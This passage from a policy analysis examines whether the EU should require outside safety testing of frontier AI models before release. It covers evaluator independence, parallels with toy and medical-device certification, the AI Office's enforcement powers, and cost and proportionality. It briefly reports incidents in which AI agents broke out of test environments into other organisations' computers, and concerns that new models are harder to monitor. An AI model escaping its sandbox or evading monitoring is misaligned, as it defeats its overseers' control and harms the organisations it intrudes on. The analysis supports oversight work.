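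People involved in the project had pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after he described the Forum's members in an earlier post as closely tied to the industry. The standard partly answers that charge, because it contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts as well as the specific questions. The checklist failed to catch the conflict in his example, a METR researcher who was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the example comes from METR's own list of disclosures.

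His criticism is still mostly right. A general duty to disclose lets evaluators decide what is relevant, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to decide well. Adding questions about recent jobs and pending offers would take almost no effort. The company's leverage over an evaluator's future access is much harder to deal with, because disclosing it does not reduce it. Only a rule that takes the choice of evaluator away from the company would reduce it.

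Stricter rules could also worsen the shortage of evaluators. A ban on anyone who worked for a leading developer in the past four years would exclude many of the people who best understand how such companies train their models. American heart specialists have a more flexible rule for writing treatment guidelines. According to Bak-Coleman, a panel member with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations affected by that tie. An evaluation team could likewise let a former OpenAI engineer help design a test of an OpenAI model but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

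### Whether a legal duty would bring more testers or weaker tests

Soder and Oueslati expect mandatory outside testing to create a market for evaluators, while critics fear it would become a formality. Both can happen at once, as they did in the Indian state of Gujarat, where audit rules produced enough auditors to serve hundreds of factories but many of the auditors' reports were false.

In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI tools that employers use in hiring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites research suggesting that the law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public, for instance by overlooking the most important risks.

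Evaluators' budgets grew quickly in 2026 even though no law guaranteed them customers, which supports the claim about supply. A permanent duty would give evaluators more reason to train staff and build secure facilities than a pledge that a company can drop. Developing experienced testers will take longer than raising money. The duty would also increase developers' demand for people who can work with evaluators, so both sides might compete for the same researchers at first.

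The quality of the tests will depend on the terms under which they are done. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies have "all the bargaining power", so the law should require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The Code's rules on methods, access and time already partly do this. The Code's main weakness is that the company still selects the evaluator and may pay it directly.

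If the EU extended the outside-testing duty to every leading model but still let companies choose their evaluators, it would probably get more evaluators but also many undemanding tests. Companies would need an evaluator for each routine release, and the quickest and least troublesome one would have an advantage. A pooled fund that assigned evaluators would remove most of that advantage. The fund could start with hacking and biology, for which several organisations already have demanding tests, and add manipulation and loss of control as more teams became able to assess them.

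## Whether a regulator's checks can replace outside testing before release

Supporters of self-assessment expect the AI Office to read the developer's report, investigate if something looks wrong, and order changes if necessary, so that the public does not have to trust the developer alone. EU authorities already supervise toys, electrical goods, medical devices and online platforms, and their record shows some of the ways such checks, and the alternatives, can go wrong.

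### What inspectors find in self-declared goods

Manufacturers assess most toys and electrical goods themselves, so checks on these goods give some idea of how often self-assessment fails. In December 2023 the European Chemicals Agency reported on a campaign in which public authorities, which had no commercial interest in the result, inspected more than 2,400 products in 26 countries for restricted chemicals. About 18% broke the rules. The rate was 16% for toys without electrical parts and 52% for electrical devices such as chargers and headphones, mostly because of lead in the solder.

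Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association for established toy makers, reported a much higher failure rate in 2024. It bought more than 100 toys from third-party sellers on ten online marketplaces and found that 80% did not meet EU safety requirements. The association paid for the study, and its members compete with those sellers.

Inspectors often pick products they already suspect, and the toy makers looked where they expected to find bad toys, so neither figure is an average for all goods on sale.

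A study from the 2010s by the testing industry's federation, now called TIC Council, compared self-declared electrical goods with certified ones. About one in six self-declared products had a fault that could cause a fire, an electric shock or an injury, against fewer than one in a hundred certified products. The federation's members earn their living from certification. Even if the measurements were accurate, certification may explain only part of the gap, because careful manufacturers are probably more willing to pay for a certificate.

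These figures are a weak argument against self-assessment of AI models. Many unsafe toys come from small sellers outside the EU whom authorities struggle to trace. The AI Office has perhaps 5 to 15 leading developers to supervise, knows who they are, and can question all of them. But checking a developer's declaration takes far more work than checking a charger, because an inspector can measure the lead in a charger and compare it with a legal limit, while no such limit exists for how much a model may help someone attack a computer network.

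### A certified implant and a queue for certificates

Outside assessment can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, and the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had the implants.

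In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits or test medical devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. The Medical Devices Regulation, adopted the same year, requires them to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

This case supports relying on the regulator, because a public authority caught what a private certifier had missed. But it also supports outside testing before release, because the authority acted only after women had been harmed, and withdrawing the product did not remove implants that surgeons had already put in.

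The lesson for AI is that an assessor has to examine the product people will use. PIP's certifier reviewed procedures and documents while the factory used a different gel. An AI developer can change a model or its filters after the test without meaning to deceive anyone, as OpenAI did with the safeguards on GPT-5.5. An audit of only a developer's procedures, which is one way to fulfil the White House pledge, would have the same weakness as the PIP audits.

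The EU responded to PIP and other failures by requiring more outside assessment, and the notified bodies could not keep up. The new law raised the share of diagnostic tests, such as those for infections, that need a notified body from about 8% to about 80%. In the autumn of 2021, about seven months before the new rules were due to apply, member states had authorised only six bodies to assess tests under them. The EU postponed the requirement for tests already on the market, then postponed it again in 2024, and some tests now have until the end of 2029.

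Makers of other medical devices faced the same obstacle. By October 2022, they had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Doctors and manufacturers warned that hospitals could lose devices they relied on. In 2023 the EU moved the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

A queue for testing AI models would probably be shorter, because testing every leading model would take roughly 40 to 120 evaluations a year, not thousands. But even a short wait matters more when developers replace their models every few months. If a law made release conditional on an outside test, a shortage of biologists could hold up a model until it was out of date. The Code of Practice avoids this by letting a signatory proceed without the test if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The EU likewise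 accepted less testing to avoid delays when it postponed its rules on diagnostics, but it did so for whole categories of products at once.

### Platform auditors without an agreed standard

The annual audits of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act are in one respect the closest parallel to checks on AI models, because the auditors also have to judge whether companies have met broad duties that have no agreed measure. A platform must assess and reduce "systemic risks", for instance to elections or children's health.

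The first audit reports appeared in November 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. The auditors found breaches of several duties, and a platform that receives such a finding has a month to explain publicly how it will respond. But reviewers had serious doubts about how much the audits could reveal. The EU's rules let auditors work from benchmarks that the platform supplies. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law at Stanford, warned shortly before the first reports that such a system would favour whatever is easy to count. Civil-society groups that studied the platforms' first risk assessments complained in 2025 that the assessments contained too little data to show whether the safeguards worked.

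Martino Lena makes much the same objection to outside testing of AI, that the experts still apply the providers' own standards. But evaluators under the Code have an advantage over the platform auditors. They test the model itself, so they can find a way past its filters regardless of which benchmark the developer prefers.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises them on its behalf. Each power normally builds on the one before, starting with requests for documents.

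Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Office can demand the documents a provider must keep, such as technical descriptions and test results, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office, can ask it to send such a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

The Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can use this power only when the documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. Investigating systemic risks does not require suspicion that the provider has broken the law, so in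 principle the Office could test every leading model on the market without a change to the Act.

The detailed rules on these evaluations, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026. They let the Office ask for access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers it runs on, and this access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and it may also have to switch off any logging that would record what the Office does. Under Article 92, the Commission decides what access is appropriate, whereas the Code leaves that judgement to the signatory at first.

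The rules on experts are also firmer than the Code's. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert but doesn't choose one, whereas under the Code the provider makes the choice.

If the Office is not satisfied, it can request measures under the European Commission's *Article 93*. The conditions differ in a slightly odd way:

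- It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. This point does not mention Article 55, on systemic risk.
- It can ask for safeguards if one of its own evaluations has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
- It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article sets no condition for this beyond the general one that the measure must be necessary and appropriate.

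When the Office considers a model dangerous, it normally evaluates the model itself before requiring new safeguards, which takes time and people. The Office could order a withdrawal without an evaluation, but a court would probably want strong evidence for such a drastic step. A provider can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and then close the matter.

As a last step, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Harvard researcher Joel Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. He gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 applies the same 3%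 to those cases. A lower maximum would give a company with something to hide a reason to refuse access and pay the smaller fine.

### What the Office asked in August 2026

Before it gained these powers, the European Commission said on its help page for the Act that technical dialogue with companies was its "first tool of choice" and that it would use formal powers only when dialogue was not enough. An official also promised Soares a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

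The first formal requests nevertheless went out within weeks, though sources differ on the date. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers and who was therefore in a good position to know, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for the first batch, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, published that weekend. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes the post.

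The Office sent questions on safety to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20, Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Office did not write to every provider, partly because it had already been in close contact with some.

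The safety questions covered protection against model theft, monitoring after release, and outside evaluation. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an interview with Virkkunen, reports that the Office asked what access companies gave their evaluators and what they did about the evaluators' recommendations. These are good questions because a company can satisfy the Code on paper by hiring an evaluator, giving it little time and ignoring its findings.

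The Office also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work. That guidance could start to make up for the lack of a standard, although the Commission would then be writing the standard, enforcing it and judging whether companies meet it.

In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 does not explicitly contain that duty. Her remark suggests that the Commission will treat a company that used no outside testers as likely to have broken the law, whatever a court might later decide.

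### Questions about incidents that the press found first

OpenAI and Anthropic received a second set of questions on 6 November, about the incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Virkkunen gave that date, though Bloomberg's sources date the approach to October. She said the Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents to the Office, as the Act requires, but the Office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

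She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for self-assessment checked by the regulator, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. Even an honest company with a duty to report can therefore leave the Office badly informed.

The Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

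Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

Such a case would test whether the Act covers incidents before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had questioned in October whether it does. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from both the development and use of their models. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released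 that month, than for the unreleased model that most of the agents ran on.

### About 40 safety staff and a panel of 60

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026. More than 40 of them, most with technical backgrounds, worked in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps the office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

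Forty people can read the Model Reports of every leading developer, but they could not test every model. Testing would take 30 to 90 full-time staff even at the lower estimate of 5 to 15 teams, assuming six people per team. The safety unit also has to handle incident reports, write guidance, talk with companies and prepare legal cases.

Pour Demain, a non-profit that works on AI policy, found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites Pour Demain's report and adds that the pool of outside evaluators is even smaller. Since then, the Digital Omnibus has increased the Office's workload by having it also supervise many AI systems built by the same companies as the underlying models.

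The Office can draw on outside experts. The scientific panel has 60 independent members and held its first meeting shortly before August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Office can appoint panel members as evaluators without a selection procedure, which should save weeks in an urgent case. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to support its work on testing models.

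The panel's membership may limit how much testing it can do. At the member states' insistence, at least 80% of its members come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, and each EU country should have at least one. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised these quotas in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), before the Commission had chosen the members. He wanted people who had tested leading models themselves, and doubted that every small country could supply one. The quotas leave at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, including Britain and the United States, where most of the leading evaluators work. They do not prove that the panel is weak, however, because the Commission could depart from the national minimum if a country had no suitable candidate.

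The Office can hire those foreign evaluators under contract. Besides the METR contract on loss of control, its call for tenders for technical help with AI safety included a part on evaluating agents, according to the European Commission. Contractors give the Office more people, but developers draw on the same small pool, and the rule on contracts in the previous 12 months may make some contractors hard to appoint for a particular case.

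The Office has also opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for general complaints, and for businesses that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules, The Brussels Times reports. Whistleblowers might have told the Office about incidents sooner than the press did. They are a good source on concealed problems but can't report a danger that no employee has noticed.

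In an open letter to EU leaders in November, civil-society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example on test results and the computing power used in training. They want the Office to go beyond requesting information and evaluate models itself and, if necessary, fine providers and have models withdrawn. The Office already has these powers, so the signatories are mainly asking for staff and political will.

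### Whether the Office can stop a release

The Office often knows that a model is coming, because a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, which can be months before release. The Office can then start a dialogue about internal tests and safeguards. But the notification does not contain the test results, and the Model Report is not due until release.

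The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens formal proceedings, including an order that keeps a model off the market. It can do this only if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A company could challenge such an order by arguing that an unreleased model is still a research model and therefore outside the definition. It could also argue that the Commission has exceeded its powers, because the AI Act authorised it to set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for evaluations and fines, not to create new kinds of order. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, so an interim order only imposes the same measure earlier. That reply seems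 reasonable for a model that is about to go on sale, but no court has ruled on either argument.

The bigger practical obstacle is evidence. To show even a prima facie breach, the Office needs specific evidence, for example that a company tested only the public version of a model and not the version without safeguards. It might learn this in a dialogue or from a whistleblower. Otherwise, it will usually find out from the Model Report, when the model is already in use.

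The fictional company Halden plans to release Halden 2, its model with much greater hacking skills, on 1 July. Suppose it used no outside evaluator and its own tests were too weak. The Office receives the Model Report on the day of release. If staff notice the problem within three weeks, they may ask for the raw results and wait another three weeks for an answer. They then consult the AI Board, choose experts from a standing list and request access to the model. If the experts start in September and test for four weeks, they will have results in October, three months after the release. An outside evaluator would have found the same flaw in June, before the release.

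This timetable is, if anything, optimistic. More than three months passed between the first requests on 24 August and Bloomberg's report that the Commission was still preparing to open proceedings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened cases against X and other platforms within months but fined nobody in the first year. Its first fine under that law, €120 million for X in December 2025, came two years after it opened the case. A provider accused of breaking the AI Act also gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

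Some of the delay is unavoidable, since a company that could lose billions of euros should have time to defend itself. Later action is still useful because most leading companies run their models on their own computers, so they can add a filter or withdraw a model within hours once they accept that there is a problem. The prospect of a large fine also gives them a reason to test properly beforehand. But judging by its early record, the Office seems unlikely to replace testing before release. To do that, it would need the results several weeks before release and enough testers to check the doubtful ones immediately.

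An evaluator hired by Halden can find a flaw before release, which the Office will rarely do, but the Office, not the evaluator, has the power to stop the release. If Halden had to send the evaluator's report to the Office a few weeks before release, the report could supply the prima facie evidence for an interim order. Under the current Code, the report can arrive up to three weeks after release.

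Embedded evaluators might make some of this evidence available earlier. For its January 2027 workshop, the AI Office has asked whether they should have access to incident records and to models that a company uses only internally, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It has also asked which risks they would assess badly. The workshop will not create any duty, and the European Commission describes it as a way to gather views on the state of the art. But if embedded evaluation becomes normal practice, the Office could treat it as part of what Article 55 requires for some risks.

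### Models that anyone can download

Checks after release can do very little about a model whose developer has published its parameters. The Office can order the developer to remove the files, and websites in the EU can take down their copies, but the copies that people have saved remain. A recall under Article 93 therefore achieves much less for such a model than a recall does for a faulty appliance. Even the PIP breast implants were easier to trace, because surgeons knew which patients had them.

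The fine still has some deterrent effect, but only on developers with money or business in the EU that the Commission can reach. A small research group abroad might have neither and still publish a dangerous model.

The Office receives the least information from the companies most likely to publish their models' parameters. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have all published the parameters of leading models and, as non-signatories, have not promised the Office a Model Report. They still have to notify the Commission and keep documents that the Office can demand, but the Office must know what to ask for before the model is released. Models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and copies of those with published parameters will remain in circulation whatever the Office decides then.

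For these models, the interim order is the only power that could prevent the harm, and the Office can use it only if someone has already tested the model and reported the results to the Office. If only the developer's own staff have done this, the Office has to rely on their account while there is still time to act.

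## Whether the duty is proportionate

A safety rule can be useful and still breach EU law if it burdens companies more than its aim justifies. The principle of proportionality, in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, limits EU action to what is necessary to achieve the Treaties' objectives. This principle binds legislators, and Article 56 of the AI Act also requires the measures in a code of practice to be proportionate to the risks.

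Legislators would have to create any duty that covers every leading developer. The Commission once had the power to give a code general validity, which could have extended the Code of Practice to companies that had not signed it. The Digital Omnibus removed that power, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

### The three steps of the test

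A measure has to meet three conditions:

1. It is suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve a legitimate aim.
2. It is necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well.
3. It is not excessive, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to a ban on exports of British cattle and beef in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998). The Commission had imposed the ban two years earlier, after British scientists linked ten cases of a fatal human brain disease to BSE, or mad cow disease. Britain argued that the ban was disproportionate, but the Court upheld it. It held that EU institutions may act before they know how real or serious a health risk is, and that a court should overturn such a measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim.

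That leeway would help the EU defend compulsory outside testing, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster. In the beef case, however, the Commission could point to ten patients. It could now cite the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence on cyber offence, but the evidence on biological weapons consists mostly of test results.

Staff of the AI Office and outside experts have tried to apply the three steps to AI. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider when a regulator may require a particular test, but not who should run it. They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the cheap ones are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. For example, testers could first give a model strong hints about where to find a flaw in a piece of software.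 If the model still can't find the flaw, it is unlikely to succeed against real targets, and the testers can stop.

Mougan and colleagues also concede that there is no clear, scientifically grounded way to decide when an evaluation is proportionate. A court would therefore have to rely heavily on the regulator's judgement.

### Which releases each rule would catch

Legislators could require outside testing of every model with systemic risk, require it only under certain conditions, or not require it at all. The Code requires it conditionally, exempting similarly safe or safer models and developers that fail to find an evaluator. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft proposed different conditions under which the Code would encourage outside assessment but not require it. Legislators could instead make assessment mandatory under those conditions.

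| | Microsoft's conditions | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the new model is compared with | Existing models with systemic risk | A safe reference model that the developer knows well, usually its own |
| Effect of in-house expertise | No outside test if the developer has enough | None |
| If there is no qualified evaluator | No outside test | No outside test, but only after an early search and with an allowance for the added uncertainty |
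| How the conditions combine | All three must hold before an outside test applies | An outside test applies unless the developer meets the terms of one exemption |

The choice of comparison matters most when a company catches up with a rival. Suppose a developer releases a model that is as good at hacking as one a competitor launched six months earlier. Under Microsoft's conditions, the new model arguably adds no risk beyond that of existing ones. The Code normally wouldn't let the developer use the competitor's model as a reference, because the developer doesn't have that model's parameters. Microsoft has a point that a second model adds less danger if criminals can already use the first. But the second model may have much weaker filters, and nobody outside the company would have checked them.

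The condition on expertise would mostly exempt the companies that build the most dangerous models, because they employ the most specialists. A start-up without biologists would easily meet this condition for the duty to apply, but its models will seldom be more dangerous than all those already on the market.

The next table compares the rules for five kinds of release. It assumes that qualified evaluators are available and that the strictest rule covers the four risks the Code specifies.

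| Release | Every model | The Code | Microsoft's conditions as a duty | No duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's flagship, far better at hacking than any rival | All four risks | Each risk that has grown | None, if it has enough cyber experts | None |
| Large developer's flagship, which only matches a rival's | All four risks | Each risk that has grown since its own reference model | None | None |
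| Faster version of a tested model, with no new abilities | All four risks | None | None | None |
| Small developer's first large model, no better than others on sale | All four risks | All four, unless it knows a comparable safe model well enough | None | None |
| Small developer's model with unmatched biology skills, and no biologists on its staff | All four risks | Each risk that has grown | Biology | None |

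Under Microsoft's conditions, the duty of outside assessment would apply only to the last release in the table, which is probably the rarest kind, whereas under the Code it applies to every new flagship there. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the Brussels-based European Policy Centre think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) expect that outside assessment may become the norm for new models in practice. Companies want their new models to stand out, so few will be able to argue that a flagship is much like the previous one.

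### What an evaluation costs

The total burden depends first on how many companies the duty covers. The Code's chairs expected it to cover 5 to 15. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted fewer than ten developers worldwide that appeared to have trained a model using more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the AI Act's threshold.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the third draft, disputes the chairs' estimate. The company says small teams are reaching the top level of performance by building on open models. Training costs support its doubts. *Defending Compute Thresholds* estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million. A run at the Act's threshold uses a tenth of that computing, so it might cost about $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

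The most detailed estimate of what an evaluation costs is an old one, from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It put an external evaluation at about €138,000 for a model trained with 10^25 operations and €410,000 for one trained with 10^26, or 0.06% and 0.02% of the investment in each model, respectively. The Future Society supports outside testing and so had an interest in a low figure, but it made some cautious assumptions, such as that a model would fail its first evaluation and need another.

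The percentages are less conservative because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as part of the investment, which brought the total for the smaller model to €234 million. A start-up that rents its computers and spends €10 million on training would pay the same fee, which would be 1.4% of its training cost.

Running standard tests is fairly cheap. In April 2025, one set of hacking tasks cost about $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and less than $2 on the open model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks cost $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt.

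*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using a model of a given quality has fallen, but benchmarking has become more expensive overall because testers want to study larger models that reason for longer. Specialists' time and custom-made tests add far more to the cost of testing.

Even a small assessment can be useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

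### How long it takes

Evaluators have often had much less than the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists published testing periods up to April 2026, collected with help from Claude. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research also received the model but declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Such a short test can cost money while giving officials almost no information.

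METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, tested for three weeks and shared preliminary results six days before the launch. So at least one leading developer has given an evaluator roughly the time set out in the Code.

Four weeks of outside testing is long compared with the pace of releases in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart. Testing would take up half that time if it could begin only after the company had finished everything else.

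### A worked example for a giant and a start-up

Consider the fictional company Halden again, together with Skerry, an equally fictional European start-up with 80 employees. The example makes these assumptions:

- An outside evaluation for one risk takes six people six weeks. At €400,000 per person per year, including overheads, that is about €280,000. Computing and test materials cost another €120,000.
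- The developer's own staff spend €200,000 worth of time supporting each evaluation, which brings the total to €600,000.
- Halden spends €2 billion a year on developing models and releases six. Two are flagships, each riskier than its predecessor in three of the four specified areas. The other four are minor versions that qualify as similarly safe.
- Skerry spends €30 million a year, including €10 million on training, and releases one model. It has built on an open model that it knows well enough to use as a safe reference. Its own model is better only at hacking.

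| | Full outside tests for every model | Outside tests under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Halden | 24 evaluations, €14.4 million, 0.72% of spending | 6 evaluations, €3.6 million, 0.18% of spending |
| Skerry | 4 evaluations, €2.4 million, 8% of spending | 1 evaluation, €0.6 million, 2% of spending |

The evaluators' fees are deliberately high. They would total €1.6 million per model for all four risks, almost four times The Future Society's highest estimate. Halden's budget is probably low for 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes a 2024 article in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that a leading model would cost about $1 billion to train that year. On the same trend, a next-generation model would cost about $10 billion.

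Delay can cost a large company far more than the tests. Suppose each new Halden flagship brings in an extra €5 million a day. A four-week delay would then cost Halden €140 million, while the three evaluations would cost €1.8 million. Skerry earns less but can't wait as long, because it spends about €2.3 million every four weeks whether or not its new model is on sale.

### Replies on cost and delay

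Soder and Oueslati call the cost minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training, and Halden's figures support them. Any mandate costs something, so the objection always has some force, but it is weak for the largest developers. Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to lower the cost further, such as standard contracts and a company employee who coordinates the evaluators' work.

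Delay is the more serious objection. Its length depends largely on when the developer brings in the evaluators. They can start on a nearly finished version while the company's own staff are still testing, and then repeat only the tests whose results the last changes might have affected. If that shortens Halden's delay to a week, the loss falls from €140 million to €35 million. If the evaluators finish before Halden's staff do, they cause no delay.

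Mougan and colleagues say that regulators should consider how far a company's difficulties are "self-inflicted". A developer that chooses its own launch date but invites evaluators only five days beforehand has a weak argument that testing delays it.

Any mandate will still cause some delay, because evaluators will occasionally find a serious flaw just before release, but that delay is a benefit of the test. The objection about delay is strong against a rule that would keep models off the market whenever evaluators were unavailable, but the Code lets the developer release the model in that case.

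### Minor updates, and models with no known danger

If Halden releases a version of a tested model that is faster but has no new abilities, repeating the full evaluations will probably reveal little. This is a decisive objection to a rule that requires full tests of every version. In the example, Halden would have to pay for 16 evaluations of its four minor versions.

Legislators could instead have an outsider rerun a fixed set of tests on every new version and move to a full evaluation only if the scores had risen or the design had changed in a relevant way. Suppose this light check takes one person one week and costs €20,000 per risk, including computing and the developer's time. Halden would then need 6 full evaluations and 18 light checks a year. These would cost about €4 million in total, only about 10% more than under the Code, and outsiders would have looked at every model.

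Light outside checks would also stop small increases in ability from adding up without anyone outside the company noticing.

A light outside check is a reasonable compromise when a developer hasn't found a risk, because its own tests may have been too weak to find one. If the model can't complete even simplified tasks, the evaluator can stop after a week. This answers most of the objection to such testing, which is that product law usually reserves outside scrutiny for products with a known hazard and that specialists have more useful work to do than confirming that a harmless model is harmless.

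Mandatory outside testing works only for a limited list of risks. Nobody could hire outsiders to look for every conceivable harm, so the objection that the duty is disproportionate counts against a mandate with no list.

### Small companies

Skerry would pay 8% of its annual spending for full tests on all four risks, while Halden would pay less than 1% for six times as many. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) similarly argues that small companies may be unable to afford outside reviews of their safety procedures, because some of the costs are the same however narrow the review is.

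appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* raised the problem when the third draft appeared. The institute, a German non-profit that helps start-ups and public bodies use AI, was ambivalent about the drafters' claim that the safety chapter was "newcomer friendly". If the chapter turned out to cover significantly more companies than the chairs expected, particularly European ones, it wanted the AI Office to reconsider whether the duties were proportionate to their size.

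The final Code lets small and medium-sized signatories send the AI Office a less detailed Model Report and ask it for help with outside evaluations. Samwald and colleagues write that the AI Office "may provide support or resources". That is not a promise of money, and the office has few safety staff to lend. EU law generally counts a company as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 employees, so a start-up can outgrow the category quickly. The Code extends these allowances to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps.

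Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because a model that helps someone grow a dangerous virus does the same harm whether 80 people built it or 8,000. A better solution is to change who pays for the tests. If Skerry paid 0.05% of its €10 million training cost into the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, it would owe €5,000. The fund would need to provide up to €2.4 million for Skerry's tests, which would be manageable if large developers contributed the $50 million or more that Koivula and Tlaie expect.

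The objection is therefore strong against a rule that makes each company pay for its own tests, and weak against one with shared funding.

### Open-weight developers

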